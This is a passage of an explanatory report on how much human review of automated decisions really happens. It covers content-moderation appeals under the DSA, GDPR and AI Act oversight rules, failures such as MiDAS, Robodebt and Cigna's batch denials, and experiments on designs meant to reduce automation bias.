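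Article 20 of the DSA requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from making these decisions solely by automated means. The requirement applies only after someone complains, and it seems to allow software to recommend a decision that a moderator then approves with little scrutiny.

Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati notes that the platforms' reports don't show whether people or algorithms examine complaints. Human review is possible even at Instagram's median of 12 minutes, which looks suspiciously fast, because a moderator can read a short post in much less time. TikTok's staffing doesn't rule out human review either, since its complaints come to about 33 per moderator per working day. That would leave some 15 minutes for each if the moderators did nothing else.

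It is also unclear whether reviewers are qualified to supervise every decision. Meta listed no Irish-speaking reviewers for Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2025, yet Facebook later restored 6.3% of the Irish-language content it had removed automatically. Staff may not have needed Irish to judge a photograph, and Meta had about 4,600 reviewers worldwide for content that doesn't depend on language. It is less clear who could have properly supervised a decision about a disputed joke or insult in Irish.

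### From appealed removals to all removals

If users appeal a share a of removals and the platform reverses a share r of those appeals, the reversals make up a·r of all removals. The Facebook figures for ordinary content in the first half of 2025 give

a = 2,253,559 ÷ 23,800,120 = 9.5%

r = 786,034 ÷ 2,253,559 = 34.9%

a·r = 3.3%

The match is slightly loose because some complaints and restored posts relate to removals from earlier periods.

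It would be tempting to conclude that 35% of Facebook's removals were wrong, or about 8.3 million. That assumes people appeal at random. If u is the share of unappealed removals that Facebook would have reversed after a complaint, the total is

a·r + (1 − a)·u

If u, the error rate among unappealed removals, is zero, the overall error rate is 3.3%. If u is 5%, the overall rate is 7.8%. It reaches 34.9% only if unappealed removals were wrong as often as appealed ones. The complaint figures can't determine u because they don't show what a reviewer would have found in the 21.5 million removals that weren't appealed. Appeals against insurers and public agencies raise the same problem.

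The breakdown by type of content gives good reason to doubt that people appeal at random:

| Reason for removal | Share automated | Share appealed (a) | Share of appeals reversed (r) | Reversals as a share of all removals (a·r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 3.6% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 13.7% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Fraud and deception | 54% | 23.8% | 54% | 12.8% |
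| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21.4% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23.0% | 17% | 4.0% |

People whose posts Facebook removed for bullying were more than six times as likely to appeal as those whose posts it removed as spam. In the cybersecurity category, 94% of appeals succeeded, probably because owners of legitimate links appealed and most scammers didn't. If appeals had been random, that rate would mean that almost all of the 1.58 million removals were wrong, which is less likely. If owners of legitimate links did appeal more often, the 94% success rate greatly overstates the error rate among removals that weren't appealed.

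But u probably isn't zero. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati points out that users may not know a platform has moderated their content, or may find the complaint process unclear. The European Commission has also preliminarily found that Meta's system for challenging decisions doesn't comply with the DSA, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Some people surely decide that appealing a deleted comment isn't worth the trouble.

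Even within the appealed cases, r depends on both how many removals were wrong and how often the second reviewer caught the errors. Facebook's 35% would result if 35% of the appealed removals were wrong and reviewers caught them all, or if half were wrong and reviewers caught 70% of those. A platform whose reviewers upheld every removal without checking would have a reversal rate of zero. LinkedIn's 69% might therefore reflect poor first decisions, careful second ones or both, and Snapchat's 12% doesn't necessarily mean that its first decisions were accurate.

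Meta also publishes the share of automated actions that it later reversed for any reason, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. The company warns that not all restored content had been moderated in error and that it doesn't reverse every error. The rate also varies a lot by language: for ordinary content on Facebook, it was 23.1% in Italian and 6.0% in Romanian. This may be because Italian moderation was worse or because Italian users complained more.

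A direct measure of accuracy would avoid some of these problems. According to Trujillo and colleagues, Facebook reported a precision of 96% for its automated moderation in the second half of 2025, meaning that 96% of the posts it acted on did break the rules. This figure may not be a direct measure, because it matches what remains after subtracting the previous half-year's 4.1% reversal rate from 100%. If Meta calculated precision from restored posts, the figure leaves out unappealed errors, as the complaint figures do. If Meta measured accuracy directly, the implied error rate of 4% is hardly more than the 3.3% already known from complaints, which would mean that very few unappealed removals were wrong.

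TikTok's figures show why the method matters. According to Social Media Today, TikTok said that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct", which implies that 2.4% were wrong. In the same period, TikTok reversed its position in about 6.9 million complaints, equal to 2.7% of the number of actions it reported taking on its own initiative under its rules. The two figures don't directly contradict each other, because complaints can also concern other decisions. Still, it is unclear how the 2.4% could include mistakes that nobody appealed.

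The cleanest solution is to have people examine a random sample of unappealed removals. If 5% of all unappealed removals were wrong, a sample of 1,000 would usually give an estimate between about 3.6% and 6.4%. Meta reports that it regularly audits random samples of decisions by its algorithms and its reviewers, but it doesn't publish the resulting error rates in its Facebook report.

### Posts wrongly left up

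When a platform wrongly leaves material up, correcting the mistake depends even more on other people complaining, since the person who posted it has no reason to. On Facebook, people who had reported ordinary content filed 1.94 million complaints after Meta left it up, and Meta then removed the content in 9.8% of cases. Figures collected by Trujillo and colleagues show that Facebook's automated moderation had a recall of 52%, meaning it caught about half the posts it should have. Its overall accuracy still rounded to 100%, because nearly all posts are harmless and leaving those alone counts as correct. Like the approval rate at the benefits agency, this figure can be high even when many problem cases are missed.

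Meta manually reviews all reports of illegal content that Facebook users submit under the DSA, and applies the original decision to duplicates. In the second half of 2025, Facebook took 9 actions for every 100 pieces of content that users reported as illegal, compared with 64 on X. The difference doesn't show that Facebook's reviewers were less careful, because many reports may have been unfounded and platforms count actions differently.

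### Independent reviewers

Outside bodies can check platforms' decisions without having to defend those decisions. They reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned 52% of the decisions in closed cases, according to the European Commission. These disputes are a tiny and highly selected share of moderation decisions, since users had to know about the service and care enough to use it.

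One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned the platform's decision in more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so rulings, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025). But it ruled for the user in some of these cases because the platform had sent no content to review, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. The default here favours the user, because a platform that does nothing can lose. This gives platforms a reason to cooperate, but it also means that the overturn rate isn't the platforms' error rate.

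Missing content remained a problem in the year to March 2026. Platforms didn't supply the necessary content in the vast majority of disputes about suspended accounts, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparenzbericht* (2026) reports that, in other disputes, reviewers rejected 70% of platforms' decisions to leave up reported hate speech and 65% of their decisions to remove posts about restricted goods.

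A reversal changes the outcome only if the platform carries it out. In the first half of 2025, Meta received 491 decisions about Facebook from such bodies, 295 of them against the company. It reports implementing the decisions in 32% of disputes. Even if all the implemented decisions were reversals, Meta carried out only a little over half of the decisions against it.

### How carefully moderators look

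The DSA figures give the number of moderators and decisions, but not how long a moderator spends on a post or whether accuracy falls during a shift. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati adds that few platforms disclose whether their moderators work full time. Much of what the public knows about the job comes from moderators' own accounts.

In 2019, Casey Newton reported in The Verge on a Facebook contractor in Phoenix, Arizona, where one moderator spent about 30 seconds on each post and handled up to 400 a day. The contractor's accuracy target was 95%, measured by comparing moderators' decisions with auditors'. Such accounts can reveal time pressure that a company doesn't publicise, but accounts from a few people at one site can't establish a typical error rate, and the job has changed since then.

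Internal checks suggested that Facebook's reviewers often made errors. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that they made the wrong decision in more than one case in ten. Neither this figure nor the Phoenix target separates easy posts from hard ones. If an AI's suggested answers were right 95% of the time, a moderator who always accepted them would meet a 95% target without reading any posts.

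Advance labels could affect moderators as they affected other reviewers. Meta gives some of its moderators a tool that highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organisations. The tool may help them find relevant words quickly, but it could also make a hateful post with no highlighted words look harmless, much as unmarked cancers looked harmless to readers in the mammogram experiment. Meta could test this by randomly turning the highlighting on or off for posts on which auditors had already agreed the correct decision. Placing these posts at different points in a shift would also show whether moderators' effort declines, as it did among coding testers.

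### When product teams have to request a review

Meta has also changed the default for reviewing its own products. Risk assessors used to check new features and updates before release for problems such as privacy violations and harm to children. In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an immediate decision from an AI system, along with conditions to meet before launch. Human review would no longer be the default, but people would still review some projects that involved new risks or where the team wanted more feedback.

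Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and keeping human experts for new or complex issues. But the documents showed that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. A former Meta executive told NPR that faster launches with less scrutiny would create higher risks. Zvika Krieger, formerly Meta's director of responsible innovation, argued that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. He added that some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-ticking.

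Krieger's point about incentives is a serious objection to opt-in review here. A user whose post Facebook has removed wants another look at it, whereas a product team that requests a review risks delaying its own launch. The people the product might harm can't request a review, because they don't know the product exists. The team must also recognise that a risk is new, which may be hardest when an outside expert would be most useful.

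Still, automating simple cases could help if it gave assessors more time for difficult ones, as it did for radiologists. That benefit became less certain at Meta in October 2025, when the company cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that more automated processes had reduced the need for manual reviews. The cuts don't show whether the AI missed more risks than people had. Meta could find out by having experts assess a random sample of the projects the AI had approved, without telling them the AI's decision.

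## Laws and documented cases in public agencies and insurance

Meta was free to decide that product teams would get a human review only if they asked for one. Organisations that decide on benefits, jobs or loans have less freedom because laws also set defaults. A law may require a person to take part from the start, or let software decide unless someone objects.

### Who has to act for a person to look

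Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a benefit. European regulators treat it as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so by default a person must take part in these decisions.

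The exceptions reverse this default. Software may decide alone if a contract makes this necessary, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law allows it. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) explains that safeguards must then apply, including a right to human intervention. If a national law let the benefits agency's AI refuse claims by itself, each refusal would stand until the claimant asked for a person to review it.

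Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so claimants lose its right to demand human intervention if a caseworker takes part. A caseworker who approved every draft unread could therefore leave claimants with fewer rights than if there were no caseworker. Regulators try to prevent this by requiring that human involvement be more than a token gesture and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

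The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) recommends a "presumption of automation by default" where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. It defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. This standard is more demanding than authority and competence, because a well-qualified caseworker with full power to overrule the AI may still catch none of its errors. But the report offers no legal interpretation, so agencies don't have to meet this standard.

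Article 22 had not changed by December 2026, although the European Commission had proposed loosening it a year earlier. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change in its first draft, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

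The UK kept the same rule after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have generally been free to let software alone make significant decisions. They must tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For most other decisions, the law no longer requires human involvement by default, but people can request human review.

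The UK rules apply when a decision has no "meaningful human involvement". To judge this, an organisation must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to assess a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations on which arrangements count as meaningful. The Act sets no minimum reading time or detection rate.

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, companies that provide high-risk AI systems must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits.

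Most of Article 14 concerns whether people can step in, not whether they examine each output. It doesn't specify what should happen to a draft if the caseworker does nothing, though a regulator might object if refusals took effect without anyone reading them, because oversight must match the risks.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to pick a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

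Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this requirement is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. They object that the duty falls on the provider, although the bias arises in the organisation using the system. A supplier could put a clear warning in the manual, and the benefits agency could still pre-fill every decision and double the caseworker's queue. The agency must assign competent overseers, but that might not prevent the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier add that automation bias is hard to prove in a given case, partly because nobody may know what the unbiased decision would have been.

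No part of Article 14 applied yet in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had postponed it until 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The delay was partly due to missing technical standards. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

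| Law | Who must act for a person to look | What the involvement requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Nobody at first; the person affected if an exception applies | More than a token gesture, with authority to change the decision | In force |
| UK rules after the 2025 Act | Usually the person affected | "Meaningful" involvement in the decision | In force since February 2026 |
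| AI Act, Article 14 | The organisation assigns overseers, who usually decide what to examine | The ability to understand, override and stop the system | Not yet applicable |

The high-risk rules do not cover systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private employer could therefore keep using an old, unchanged hiring system indefinitely without meeting the oversight requirements.

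Several US states have also adopted rules for public-sector AI that include human review. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that policymakers may assume a person is exercising judgment just because one is present. The cases below give some support to that concern, although several of the systems followed fixed rules rather than using modern AI.

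### Recommendations that staff could overrule

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend which case or action immigration staff should consider next. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained redacted manuals for it, and The Guardian reported on them in November 2024. Staff who rejected a recommendation had to write an explanation and tick boxes giving their reasons. They could accept one without explanation by clicking a button and confirming that they had updated other Home Office systems.

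Accepting the tool's recommendation was the easiest way to finish, but staff still had to click something, so the answer was not strictly pre-filled. The Home Office described the tool as a rules-based workflow system and said that a caseworker reviewed every recommendation on its individual merits. It declined to comment on whether the design favoured acceptance.

The manuals are good evidence of what the form required, but not of how staff behaved. The reporting included no rejection rate and no independent measure of how often the recommendations were wrong. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people flagged fewer values when disagreeing took more work, so the Home Office form probably discouraged some rejections. The reasons staff give for rejecting a recommendation can still be useful, since they may show where the tool goes wrong. But if staff don't also give reasons for accepting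 a recommendation, a manager can't tell whether they considered it first.

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined how much help they could get. The profile stood unless an adviser changed it. Research by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that advisers changed the profile in 0.58% of cases.

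Working conditions suggest that the algorithm's accuracy does not fully explain such a low rate. The European Union report describes heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. The system also presented its results in ways that made them hard to check. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. An adviser under such a ban could examine a case carefully, find a mistake and still leave the profile unchanged.

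The 0.58% therefore reflects two failures that need different remedies. More time would help an adviser who had no time to read the file, but not one whose manager had forbidden changes. The government had presented the profile as support for the adviser, who officially made the final decision. In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that a statute, not a ministerial regulation, should have set the rules on what data to collect. The ruling didn't establish how many profiles were wrong. The government abandoned the system the following year.

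### When silence counted as an answer

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013 to detect fraudulent benefit claims. The software compared claimants' information with employers' records and sent a questionnaire when the two conflicted. If a claimant didn't reply within ten days, the system could automatically issue a fraud finding. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked because they had stopped claiming benefits.

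An unreviewed draft at the benefits agency might lead to a wrongly refused payment, whereas someone in Michigan who didn't answer a message could be accused of fraud and told to repay the benefits, along with a penalty of up to four times the amount.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 and reported these results:

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
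|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

An earlier review of 22,427 automated findings had put the error rate at 93%, a figure that still appears in many accounts of the case.

Cases with human involvement had far fewer errors, but that involvement may not have caused the whole difference. Suppose that 85 of every 100 accusations in both groups were false at the start. To reach an error rate of 44% while keeping all 15 correct accusations, staff would have had to drop 73 of the 85 false ones. That is a detection rate of 86%, higher than in almost any of the experiments with reviewers. Staff may have done well because errors were so common. More likely, the two groups of cases also differed from the start, since nobody assigned them at random.

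The figures also depend on what the agency counted as wrong. It may have reversed some findings because there was too little evidence, even though the claimant had broken the rules. Still, 44% of the second group is almost 10,000 findings, all made with some human involvement. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and later refunded about $21 million. In 2022, the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

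Australia's Robodebt scheme put a similar burden on people who had received welfare. From 2016 to 2019, software compared their reported income with tax records and generated debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff formally had to check the notices, but according to the European Union report, many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. The government later agreed to refund hundreds of millions of dollars.

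The Robodebt staff had the power to overrule the software, which many Polish advisers lacked. Under the examination rule, the targets gave staff a reason not to look closely, because every minute spent on one file delayed the next. A law that guarantees authority to override the software doesn't remove the pressure to meet targets.

### Claims denied in batches

The clearest evidence of reviews too short to involve any reading comes from health insurance. Cigna, a US insurer, used a system called PxDx to check whether the tests and procedures billed were ones it considered acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. If they weren't, the software prepared a denial for a company doctor to sign. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

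All 300,000 reviews would have taken about 100 hours. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that doctors could submit 50 denials at a time in about ten seconds, without opening a patient's file. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month. Even if that doctor had spent 160 working hours only on those claims, each would have received less than ten seconds.

Formally, this was close to mandatory review, because many states require a doctor to consider a claim before an insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. A doctor did handle each claim, but the software had already entered the denial, and the doctor could approve a whole batch with a single action. The review times are strong evidence that doctors approved denials without scrutinizing them, although they don't show how many denials were wrong. If the list of acceptable procedures was accurate, most of the denials could have been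 right.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx used simple sorting technology, not AI, to speed up payment for routine, low-cost tests. The company also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. A review after treatment can't delay that treatment, but it can still leave the patient with the bill. Cigna had estimated that only about 5% of people would appeal such a denial.

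Reports like these can establish that a particular design failed, but not how often similar designs fail. Cigna's review times were too short for a careful reading of each file, and Michigan's own review confirmed tens of thousands of wrong findings. But journalists, campaigners and courts investigate systems that have drawn complaints, and few people write about an agency whose reviewers catch its software's errors. Four failures could come from ten such systems or ten thousand. To estimate the rate, researchers would need a random sample from a list of all comparable systems, including those that nobody has complained about.

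### Medicare Advantage appeals

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Figures on these plans partly avoid this problem because they cover nearly every plan, not just those in the news. Plans often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before paying for it. If the insurer refuses, the refusal stands unless the patient or a doctor appeals.

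KFF, a US health policy research organisation, published figures for 2024 in January 2026. Insurers fully or partly denied about 4.1 million requests, or 7.7% of the total. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials that reached appeal. The share of all denials that insurers reversed this way was therefore

0.115 × 0.807 = 9.3%

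That is roughly 380,000 denials. About 3.6 million more went unchallenged. The 80.7% figure can't be applied to those because people don't appeal at random, which is also true of appeals over posts removed from social media.

A random sample gives a better estimate of the overall error rate. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department reported on 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 large insurers had issued during one week in June 2019. It found that 13% of such denials met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should probably have approved them. That rate is much lower than the reversal rate on appeal, but 13% of 4.1 million denials a year would still be more than 500,000.

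Subtracting the 380,000 reversals from the 500,000 does not show how many errors remained, because the two figures come from different years. An appeal may also succeed because the doctor sends a document missing from the first request, in which case the insurer's first decision may have been reasonable on the information it had. The figures also don't separate denials that involved AI from those that people made without it.

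Reviewing every denial again by default would reach patients who are too ill to appeal or don't know they can. It would also require almost nine times as many second reviews. If insurers didn't hire more reviewers, each denial might get less attention than an appeal gets now. Appeals also often come with a doctor's explanation or new records, which a default second review would lack.

The next stage already happens by default. If an insurer upholds its denial on appeal, Medicare's rules require it to send the case to an independent reviewer without waiting for another request. The patient therefore has to appeal only once for a person outside the insurer to check a denial that the insurer upholds. This design keeps the number of outside reviews manageable, but it does nothing for the 88.5% of denials that nobody appeals.

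### What job seekers want from review

Few people use these procedures, but they may still value having them. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 US job seekers to make eight choices each between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision, how often the system wrongly rejected qualified applicants, and which protections it offered.

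| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that people chose it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation from the start, on request | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
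| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

The study calls requesting a human evaluation from the start an "opt-out" because the applicant opts out of the AI, though it is an opt-in to human review. Job seekers valued human involvement that they didn't have to request about twice as much as either form of review on request.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether people want appeals mainly to correct mistakes. If so, people should value an appeal more when the system makes more mistakes. If they expected a re-review to correct half of all wrongful rejections, they would expect it to save 5 in every 100 qualified applicants at an error rate of 10%, and 15 at 30%. Based on how much people valued lower error rates, the appeal should then have added about 7 points in the first case and 21 in the second.

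The value of an appeal hardly changed with the error rate, and any difference was probably smaller than 3 points. People may have expected appeals to correct very few mistakes, but then error correction could explain only a small part of the 15.6 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that job seekers may value an appeal partly as a sign of respect. They also note that some people may have taken the offer of an appeal as a hint that the system performed better than stated.

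The choices were hypothetical, nobody could reject both systems, and the appeals took no time or effort, unlike real ones. People who say they want a right to appeal might still not use it after a rejection, much as most Medicare Advantage denials go unchallenged. Some laws also don't guarantee that a request will be granted. New York City requires employers that use certain hiring software to explain how applicants can request an alternative process, but the city's rules don't require employers to provide one.

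Job seekers preferred "AI suggests, human decides" to "AI screens applicants first, human decides" by only 3 points, and the gap didn't grow when the AI made more mistakes. Yet under the second arrangement, no person sees the applicants whom the AI rejects. An employer could therefore satisfy most applicants' wish for a human decision without anyone reviewing the AI's wrongful rejections.

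## Changes to review that have been tested as remedies

Laws can require a human decision, but organisations still have to get the person to examine what the AI produced. Researchers have tested several ways to do this. Most of the tests with AI lasted a single session, so they can't show whether the benefits continue over months of routine work.

### Judging before the AI's answer appears

The benefits agency could make its caseworker enter "grant" or "refuse" before seeing the AI's draft. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

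*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an early test in which 199 people viewed photographs of meals online. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the ordinary versions, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing versions, people either decided before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it.

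When the AI was wrong, people followed its choice of ingredient 64% of the time in the ordinary versions and 48% in the forcing versions. Forcing raised the share of right answers from 8% to 27%. People without AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing removed less than half of the harm from bad advice. The three forcing versions didn't clearly differ, so the study gives no reason to prefer having people decide first over a "show me" button.

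Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 56% in the ordinary versions and 57% in the forcing ones. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. That fall could be due to chance, but if it is real, it would matter a great deal for an AI that is nearly always right. At the agency, the same changes in accuracy would mean about 4 more right decisions on the 20 wrong drafts and about 49 more wrong decisions on the 980 good ones. Trained caseworkers would probably add fewer errors than the online volunteers, who were estimating carbohydrates.

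When the AI was wrong, people also did best with the versions they least liked and trusted. An agency that chose its software by staff preference might therefore pick the version with which staff catch the fewest errors.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's assessment protects people from its errors only if they keep their correct answers afterwards. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge from witness statements how likely three defendants were to be guilty. In the last case, the AI's assessment contradicted the evidence. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66% got it right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. The first group then saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change their answers, after which only 43% were right. At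 the same step, 34% of the other group were right, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's wrong answer, while 67 settled on "medium" probability of guilt. Measuring only how often people agreed with the AI would have understated its influence, since it had drawn many of them away from the right answer.

Order had a clearer effect in a larger experiment on skin conditions. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and 153 primary care doctors to diagnose a wider range of conditions. They randomly assigned people to see the AI's suggestion before or after giving their own first answer. When the AI was wrong, both the public and the doctors did worse if they saw its suggestion first. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed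 Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, doctors deferred especially strongly when they saw a language model's written explanation before answering.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit from having doctors answer before seeing the AI's analysis. The trial gave 70 doctors up to six cases based on real patients. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, with no clear difference between the groups. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. But the AI scored 87% on its own, compared with 75% for doctors without it, so relying on it usually helped. The trial also had no planted errors, so it provides little evidence of how well either order helps doctors catch a mistake.

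In the same trial, an AI asked for a second opinion often repeated the doctor's diagnoses. It received the doctor's answer along with the case, with instructions to analyse the case independently first. In a sample of these cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it hadn't received the doctor's answer. An agency that wants two independent opinions should therefore run the AI before giving it the caseworker's answer.

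Other results are also mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce AI's influence on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that forcing can worsen automation bias.

The main drawback is that the AI saves no time if the caseworker first has to decide every claim without it. The agency could require this only for a random sample, or for decisions where an error would be especially harmful. Many people in the guilt experiment abandoned a correct first answer, so it might also help to send disagreements with the AI to a colleague instead of asking the caseworker to reconsider alone. None of these experiments tested that arrangement.

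### Asking for reasons

Requiring a written reason for only one of two choices makes that choice harder. The best-known trial of this requirement involved antibiotic prescribing and did not use AI. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, tested several measures at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles over 18 months. In one, doctors had to justify in writing any antibiotic they ordered for an illness it wouldn't help. The justification went into the patient's record, which showed "no justification given" if the doctor left the box empty.

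Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits with this measure, and from 24.1% to 13.1% at practices with none of the measures, so the fall was 7 percentage points larger with the measure. Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017) found that inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the year after the prompt ended, so the effect depended at least partly on keeping the prompt in place.

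The trial added the extra work to a choice that was already wrong under the guidelines. An agency doesn't know in advance which drafts are wrong, so asking reviewers for a reason only when they reject a draft, as the UK Home Office's immigration tool does, will discourage good objections along with bad ones.

The examination rule gives a rough idea of what happens if approval needs a reason too. Let a be the effort of writing a reason for approval. A caseworker who approves without looking always pays a, while one who finds an error pays k, the burden of disagreeing, instead. Looking is then worthwhile if

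p·d·(L − k + a) > c

With the earlier values (d = 0.8, L = 100, c = 1) and a disagreement burden of 50, the caseworker looks only if more than 2.5% of drafts are wrong. If approving takes 40 units of effort, the threshold falls to about 1.4%, so a caseworker whose AI is wrong 2% of the time starts looking again.

Boilerplate undoes most of this. If the caseworker can paste "evidence reviewed, decision correct" into the box, a might be 2, and the threshold falls only to 2.4%. The antibiotic trial is a poor guide to this risk because doctors could avoid writing anything by not prescribing. A caseworker who has to justify both answers can't avoid the box and will have to fill it in 1,000 times a week. At one minute each, that would take almost 17 of the caseworker's 40 hours.

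*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists asking reviewers for their reasons for acceptance and rejection as one forcing design, but warns that too much disruption can raise mental workload and lower performance. A narrower question might be harder to answer with boilerplate. For example, the agency could ask the caseworker for the monthly income on the claimant's payslip and compare the answer with the figure in the draft. The caseworker would have to open the payslip if the AI's figure weren't on the same screen to copy. This is only a suggestion, and it would catch errors about income but not a misapplied rule.

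### Planting errors to keep people looking

The experiments on coding agents and teaching videos planted errors to measure how many people would notice. Planting them regularly could also keep reviewers alert, which is partly why airports project fictitious weapons onto X-ray images of luggage. Officers learn soon afterwards whether they spotted the fictitious weapon, but they may never hear about a real one they missed.

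Laboratory research supports the idea that rarity itself causes misses. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools among overlapping pictures of objects, a rough imitation of baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) later found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback helped people keep finding targets during stretches when they were rare.

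Airports seldom learn how many real weapons their officers miss, so it is much harder to show that projected images help officers catch them. Officers might also score well on projected images because they have learned what those images look like. A limited search found no trial comparing reviewers of AI output who regularly received planted errors with reviewers who didn't.

In theory, planting a few errors could get reviewers to start checking again. In the earlier example, a caseworker stopped checking when the AI's error rate fell to 1%, because checking was worthwhile only above about 1.4%. Adding 5 wrong drafts to every 1,000 would raise the rate to about 1.5%, enough to make checking worthwhile again. This assumes that missing a planted error has consequences for the caseworker as serious as missing a real one, so somebody would have to follow up on misses.

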